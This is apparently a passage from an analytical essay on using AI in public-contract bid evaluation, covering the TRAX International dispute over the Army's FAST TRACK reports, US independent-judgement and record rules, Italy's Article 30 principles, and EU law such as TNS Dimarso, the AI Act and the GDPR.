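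Marking first saves no time, so its value depends on whether a machine's second opinion improves the result. In the British averages, one reviewer's ranking agrees with another's at 0.24. By a rough calculation, averaging the first reviewer with the model raises this to 0.28, and averaging two human reviewers raises it to 0.31. The model therefore gives more than half the benefit of a second reviewer, which supports Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that it could replace one of several reviewers at the first stage. For panellists, however, averaging in the model lowers agreement with another panellist from 0.38 to 0.35.

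Using the software to check the panel's marks avoids averaging. The panel marks the bids, and the software flags those where its own mark differs strongly from the panel's. Another person then reads those bids without knowing whether the software marked them higher or lower. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a similar safeguard in research funding. Its models pick out the weakest proposals, two experts read them quickly, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also find it weak. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews. A model's mistake takes up some of the experts' time but cannot by itself cause a good proposal to be rejected.

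Cross-checking works only if evaluators can disagree with the software without risk to themselves. Zhejiang also compares experts' marks with the software's, but it puts large deviations on the experts' records, which gives them a reason to guess the software's marks. An authority that wants independent marks should have the bid read again when an evaluator and the software disagree, and should keep the disagreement out of the evaluator's file.

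In Portugal, software drafted the summaries of applications from the companies seeking to expand abroad. The applications ran to more than 50 pages. Summaries that officials wrote before they had the tool scored 0.77 for similarity to the software's, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. With the tool, their summaries scored 0.99, and measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Marques and colleagues count this as an improvement because the summaries became more uniform, but it also means that officials kept the software's text almost word for word. They may have checked it and found nothing to change, but the similarity scores, which come from only 11 applications, cannot show whether they did.

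*Accountable AI* (idw, 2026) describes a design from Constructor University in Germany for company purchasing that would give the model a narrower job. The model would interpret the request, organise the suppliers' evidence and explain the result, while explicit rules and human decisions settled the outcome. A public buyer could divide the work similarly. For school meals, the software could set out the evidence as Tillipman's conditions require, and the published formula could combine the marks. An official would still have to read and mark the staffing plans. This is slow, and most of the time that drafting tools save comes from skipping it.

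## What the law requires of the official who decides

The Portuguese officials who kept their software's summaries almost word for word were handling requests for funding. If American officials did the same with a report on competing bids, the losing firm could sue and argue that nobody had really made the decision. Its success would depend heavily on what the officials wrote down and what the firm could find out.

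### Independent judgement in American law

The main American rule is section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers the choice of winner in negotiated purchases. The official who decides, called the source selection authority, must compare the proposals against the published criteria. She may use reports prepared by others, but the decision must represent her "independent judgment", and she must record her reasons.

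The reports usually come from an evaluation board, whose members read the bids and list the strengths and weaknesses of each. The authority can agree with everything the board wrote. She can also overrule the board, as McNamara overruled the officers on the TFX, but she must then explain why. The regulation dates from when only people wrote such reports, and it does not address how she should treat one drafted by a program.

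A losing bidder can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court that hears claims against the federal government. Judges there ask whether the agency followed its own tender documents and gave rational reasons; they do not pick the better bid. Two recent cases, neither involving AI, show how much explanation they expect. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the court blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the Army had not connected anything in the two competing bids to the ratings it gave them. In the other case, the agency had said only that the more expensive bid was superior, and the court wanted to know why the agency was willing to pay more for it, according to PubKGroup's *Best Value Tradeoff Requires More than Boilerplate Pablum*. A reason such as "a second shift of technicians, so that tests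 can continue at night" would stand a much better chance than "a stronger staffing plan", which would probably not be enough.

The rewrite of the regulation may drop the sentence about independent judgement. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* (The Nash & Cibinic Report, 2025) explains that the 2025 model text moves evaluation and award into a new Subpart 15.2. The final wording is still undecided. The FAR Council is also moving much of the procedural detail into guidance outside the regulation, according to National Law Review, and bidders generally can't enforce guidance in court.

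The duty to give reasons is more likely to survive than the duty to be independent. The Army order that the court blocked fell under streamlined procedures outside Part 15, but the court still demanded an explanation because the Administrative Procedure Act requires one that judges can review. Agencies will therefore have to explain their awards whatever happens to section 15.308. But if the word "independent" were removed, it would be easier to defend an official who signed a well-written explanation produced by software.

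### An AI trial at White Sands

The Army awarded Southwest Range Services the latest contract to support work at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, worth $449 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026). A rival bidder, TRAX International, protested to GAO. It argued that the Army had evaluated the bids unreasonably and that Southwest Range had a conflict of interest because it might have to review products made by its own affiliates.

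In *TRAX International Corporation* (May 2026), GAO denied the protest because it found that the Army's admitted mistake, wrongly giving TRAX one weakness, had not harmed TRAX's chance of winning. Bid protesters in the United States have to show this kind of harm, called *competitive prejudice*. If an official pays extra for a bid with six strengths and no weaknesses over one with two strengths and two weaknesses, removing one of the loser's weaknesses still leaves the winner far ahead. In a contest as close as the one for the Magnox clean-up, the same mistake could have changed the result.

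TRAX then filed a complaint in the Court of Federal Claims. It called the mistaken weakness "a classic AI hallucination", with invented references to TRAX's proposal that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). The Army replied that the source selection authority had not used AI but, by TRAX's account, refused to say whether the board had. The authority had adopted the board's findings, so an error made by software could have reached the final decision even if the authority had not used the software.

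The Army had in fact run an AI system on the bids. It had asked an analyst to test a platform called FAST TRACK for use in future competitions, and the analyst used it to generate evaluations of three live proposals. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of these evaluations and had found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the other two had also gone to people working on the award. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* gives the details.

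| AI report on | Who received it | Overlap with the board's own evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TRAX | Three people, including the contracting officer and two board members | Minimal |
| Southwest Range Services | The same three people | Minimal |
| A third bidder | The whole board | Several passages nearly identical, sentence for sentence |

The government argued that the reports had played no part in the award and so should be kept out of the administrative record, the file a court reviews when it judges an agency's decision. The court ordered them into the record, in a decision it reissued publicly on 22 September 2026.

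The court gave three reasons. First, the reports compared the actual bids, so they were relevant. Second, they probably dated from before the board finished its work, because they overlapped with the board's text, although the government claimed otherwise. Third, officials had looked at them. An agency *considers* a report when its decision-makers have it in front of them, even if they think it is useless. It *relies* on a report only if the report affects the decision. The record has to include everything the agency considered.

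This rule is sensible because if the record contained only what the agency admitted relying on, the agency could settle the main factual dispute by leaving documents out. The court found the near-identical passages about the third bidder only because it had both texts to compare. Two people who read the same bid may well pick out the same phrases, but they rarely write several passages that match sentence for sentence.

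### Why TRAX still lost

TRAX won access to the reports but lost the case. The copied passages concerned the third bidder, while TRAX was disputing the comparison between itself and Southwest Range. There was little overlap for those two bids, and TRAX could not trace any error in the findings it challenged to the software. The Army had admitted that one weakness was a mistake, but people also make mistakes, and its origin remained unproven. According to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*, the court held that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. It also refused to give the Army's findings less deference just because AI might have contributed to them.

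Before the ruling, some lawyers had thought the Army would bear more of the burden of proof. Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey told Federal News Network that agencies would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's work. The court instead expected TRAX to show that the AI had done damage.

The result follows from the ordinary rule on prejudice. A court that cancelled awards whenever an evaluator had seen an AI report would cancel many sound ones. However, the rule is hard on the bidder, because only the agency knows how its board wrote the evaluation. A court could shift the burden to the agency in narrow circumstances. For example, where the official text nearly matches the AI's, it could require the agency to show that somebody had checked those passages against the bid. TRAX would have lost under that test too, since the overlap on its own bid was minimal,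 but the third bidder would have had a strong case.

A future protester may do better to leave the software out of its main argument. National Law Review suggests that a file that fails to explain the ratings could support a challenge even without proof that AI caused a particular error. The Army lost the January case in roughly this way. The bidder didn't need to know who or what had written the evaluation, because the file showed that the reasons were missing.

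The dispute has since moved from the Army's evaluators to the government's lawyers. On 5 October the court ordered the government to provide more information about its declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the court had told four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for misstating facts about the Army's use of AI. Such an order gives the lawyers a chance to answer and does not itself punish anyone, but it may influence agencies more than the September ruling did. A contracting officer who tells her lawyers that nobody used AI will now have to be sure that no analyst was testing it.

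### When the bidder cannot find out

TRAX got as far as it did because the FAST TRACK reports still existed. An earlier protester, Salient CRGT, had much less evidence. It had offered to do cloud computing and software work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for $550 million, and lost to Omni Fed's $472 million offer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Omni Fed to Proceed With $472 Million IT Order From DOD Agency* (2026). Among other complaints, Salient alleged that the agency had let AI do the evaluation in place of its own evaluators. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* recounts that Salient then abandoned the argument, seemingly because it had no information to support it. GAO dismissed that claim and denied the protest in January 2026. The decision therefore leaves open whether the agency used AI and whether it would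 have been allowed to.

Some agencies tell bidders that they may use AI but keep no record of what it produces. In a notice described by Burr & Forman, US Special Operations Command told bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It promised that officials would make every final judgement, but it also described the tool as "an output-only system" whose reports nobody saves. A firm that lost that competition because the software misread its bid would have no AI report to compare with the official evaluation.

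The TRAX ruling covers reports that officials considered, but it does not oblige agencies to preserve every AI analysis, as National Law Review points out. It might even encourage agencies to delete more, because saved AI reports give losing bidders material for a lawsuit, and an agency that saves nothing can describe its evaluation as the work of its staff.

The White House budget office, OMB, sets separate safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Its April 2025 memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on such things as people's rights, safety or access to important government services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. These duties would be useful in bid evaluation. For example, before any evaluator saw FAST TRACK's reports,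 testing might have shown whether it invented references.

It is hard to decide when a bid evaluation qualifies as high-impact. If officials make all the final judgements, an agency can avoid the extra duties by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the award. An outsider would struggle to test that statement for the same reason that Salient struggled to prove its claim. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in high-impact bid evaluations. Yet an industry lawyer quoted in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) expects misuse to be hard to prove where agencies do not report their systems as high-impact. Courts also tend to treat OMB memoranda as instructions to agencies, which private firms cannot enforce.

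### What a federal rule could add

No federal acquisition rule covers AI in bid evaluation, so industry representatives and legal experts are urging the FAR Council to set a standard. Federal News Network reported this eight days after comments closed on the rewrite of FAR Part 15.

Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, wants agencies to disclose in the tender documents whether and where they will use AI. He told Federal News Network that checking whether a bid complies with the instructions is different from evaluating it. A firm that expects software to check for required documents can label them clearly, while a firm that expects software to evaluate its approach may start writing for the software.

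Disclosure alone would not have helped Salient prove anything. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists questions that losing companies could reasonably ask, including how the agency used the tool, whether it treated all bidders consistently and whether evaluators validated the findings themselves. An agency can answer them convincingly only if it has kept the instructions it gave the software, the software's output, and a note of who received the output and what they changed. Storing these records would cost very little next to a $449 million contract. The main drawback is that an agency that kept them would face more lawsuits than one that deleted them, so a rule for all agencies would work better than leaving the choice to each one.

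Until there is such a rule, bidders have to ask whether AI was used to review their proposals. National Law Review advises losing firms to use the debriefing to find out whether anyone generated AI reports on their proposals, when, and who read them. The agency may not answer fully, but a false answer would look bad later in court.

### Italy's three principles

Italy does have a rule. Article 30 of its 2023 public contracts code tells authorities to automate their work where possible, including with AI, and sets three conditions for automated decisions:

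- *Knowability*: every bidder has the right to know that an automated process is making decisions about it, and to receive meaningful information about the logic.
- *Non-exclusivity*: a person must be able to check the automated decision and to confirm or reject it.
- *Non-discrimination*: the authority must take technical and organisational steps to prevent discriminatory effects on bidders.

Judges first developed the principles outside procurement, in disputes over teachers' assignments. After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got places nearer home, and the ministry could not satisfactorily explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used in this way is an administrative rule written in mathematical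 form, so citizens must be able to understand it and judges must be able to review it. In a second ruling that December, the court set out the three principles. It added that software companies cannot use confidentiality to avoid them, because a firm that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that goes with it.

Article 30 also requires authorities that buy or develop such tools to secure the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how they work, and to publish a list of the tools they use. Tillipman's hypothetical official had a licence that kept her from finding out how her software reached its ratings. In Italy, her authority would have had to secure that information. If the same rules had applied to the Army, TRAX could have looked for FAST TRACK on the Army's list and, if the system counted as making decisions, demanded an explanation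 before it sued.

The article's weak point is that its three principles apply only to decisions taken by automation, so an authority can claim that its software merely advised the panel. The US Army made much the same claim about FAST TRACK. An Italian court could reject such a claim if the panel had copied the software's text, but the bidder would first have to find out about the copying.

Source code explains much less about a language model's scores than about the teachers' algorithm's assignments. The teachers' algorithm applied fixed rules about rank and preference, so an expert with the code could work out why a particular teacher went to a particular province. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical settings acquired in training, so an expert could learn very little from its source code about why a bid got 22 points. Most commercial developers would not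 hand over the code in any case. A strict reading of the article might keep authorities from using many of the best models, while a loose reading might let them offer a general description of the software, from which a bidder could not learn why it lost.

The second principle also requires less than it may seem to, since it calls only for a person who can reject the result. Research on automation bias suggests that an official may have the power and training to overrule the software and still never do it. Italy's 2025 AI law is plainer about responsibility in stating that, across public administration, AI may only support decisions and a person remains solely responsible for them. This is close to Ponce Solé's version of the reserve of humanity. The law makes clear whom a bidder can hold responsible, but it cannot ensure that this person has read the bids.

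### How much method European buyers must reveal

Outside Italy, most European bidders depend on general procurement law, which leaves evaluators considerable freedom over their methods. The leading case is *TNS Dimarso*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016. The Flemish government had invited bids for a housing survey and announced that quality and price would each count for 50 points, but not that the panel would rate quality only as high, satisfactory or low. Dimarso lost and complained that it should have been told about the scale.

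The court held that an authority has to publish its criteria and their weights but not the method it uses to mark the bids. It also held that the method must not change the criteria or their weights, and that the authority should in principle choose the method before opening the bids, unless it can show why that was impossible.

A coarse scale can come close to breaking the first limit. Suppose detailed marking would give two bids 48 and 38 points for quality, but the panel rates both "high". The higher-quality bid loses its 10-point lead, and price decides between them even though quality officially counts for half the score.

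A language model that gives most bids similar marks, as Gemma did with the British grant applications, has the same effect. A losing bidder could argue that this changed the weights in breach of *Dimarso*. The authority would reply that human markers also differ in how widely they spread their marks, and it isn't clear which side would win.

The second limit could also prove awkward for buyers. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the marking, different versions will assess the early and late bids, even though the authority seemed to have fixed its method by choosing the model and writing its instructions before opening the bids. Evaluators also change when a panel member falls ill, but with software an authority can prevent the change by insisting on one fixed version.

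Under EU law, a contracting authority must tell a losing bidder, within 15 days of a request, why its bid failed or, if the bid was admissible, what advantages the winning bid had. These rules apply whether a person or a program scored the bids, but they don't entitle the bidder to know which did.

### Two European laws that mostly miss companies

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems with uses it lists as "high-risk", which include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets essential public benefits, and assisting judges. The list does not include evaluating bids for public contracts. The duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight that apply to a tool for sorting CVs therefore do not normally apply to a tool that marks catering bids. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but a losing caterer does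 not have that right.

There may be borderline exceptions, such as software that scores the CVs of the site managers a builder proposes. Assessing individuals for work somewhat resembles recruitment, but the argument for treating it as recruitment is weak because the authority is choosing a contractor and will not employ the managers itself.

The omission is defensible if the list is meant to protect individuals from losing a job or a benefit. A company that loses a contract can usually afford a lawyer and already has procurement remedies. Still, hundreds of people can lose their jobs when one bad evaluation moves a contract to another firm, and none of them has any standing in the competition.

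Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Most bidders cannot invoke it, because the regulation covers data about living individuals and most bidders are companies. A freelance interpreter who bids in her own name could invoke Article 22, but a translation agency with 40 employees could not, even if the same program rejected both bids for the same reason.

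The interpreter would also have to show that the decision was based "solely" on automation. An official's signature on the award does not necessarily defeat that claim. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. She could make the same argument about a software ranking that the panel nearly always follows. To prove this, she would need to know how often the panel departs from the ranking, and only the authority has those figures.

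Article 30 of the Italian code fills much of this gap. The Council of State drew on the GDPR when it wrote its three principles, and the code then gave the resulting rights to every business that bids. Other countries could do the same without waiting for the EU to amend either law.

### A good reason for a bad choice

Courts in all these systems are much better placed to judge an official's reasons than her choice. If an official reads both bids carefully, writes sensible reasons and picks a firm that turns out to be hopeless, the award will probably survive a challenge by the losing bidder. If she signs a software report without opening either bid, the award is at risk even when the report happens to favour the better firm, at least if the loser can find out how she decided.

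Judges have good reasons not to re-mark bids. They know less than the Army about running a missile range, and they review the decision on what was known before the winner started work. If they re-marked bids whenever a loser asked, losing bidders would have reason to challenge every large award. Judges can instead check the official's written reasons against the bids and the criteria.

A written statement of reasons used to be fairly good evidence of thought, because somebody had to think to write it. A language model now needs only a minute to write two pages of sensible reasons for choosing either bid. Tillipman's warning about longer but emptier files applies here, since a court that checks only whether the reasons fit the documents may be checking the software's work.

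The usual remedy has a similar limit. TRAX asked the court for a new evaluation and decision, not for the contract. An agency that loses such a case can evaluate the bids again, explain its reasoning better and choose the same firm. Sometimes that is the right outcome, because the first choice was sound and only the explanation was poor.

Agencies could give judges better evidence than polished prose by having evaluators record their own marks before seeing the software's. The file would then show the evaluators' initial judgments and any later changes. If an evaluator had marked a staffing plan at 31, read the software's report and lowered the mark to 22, a court could see the change and ask the agency what in the bid had changed her mind.
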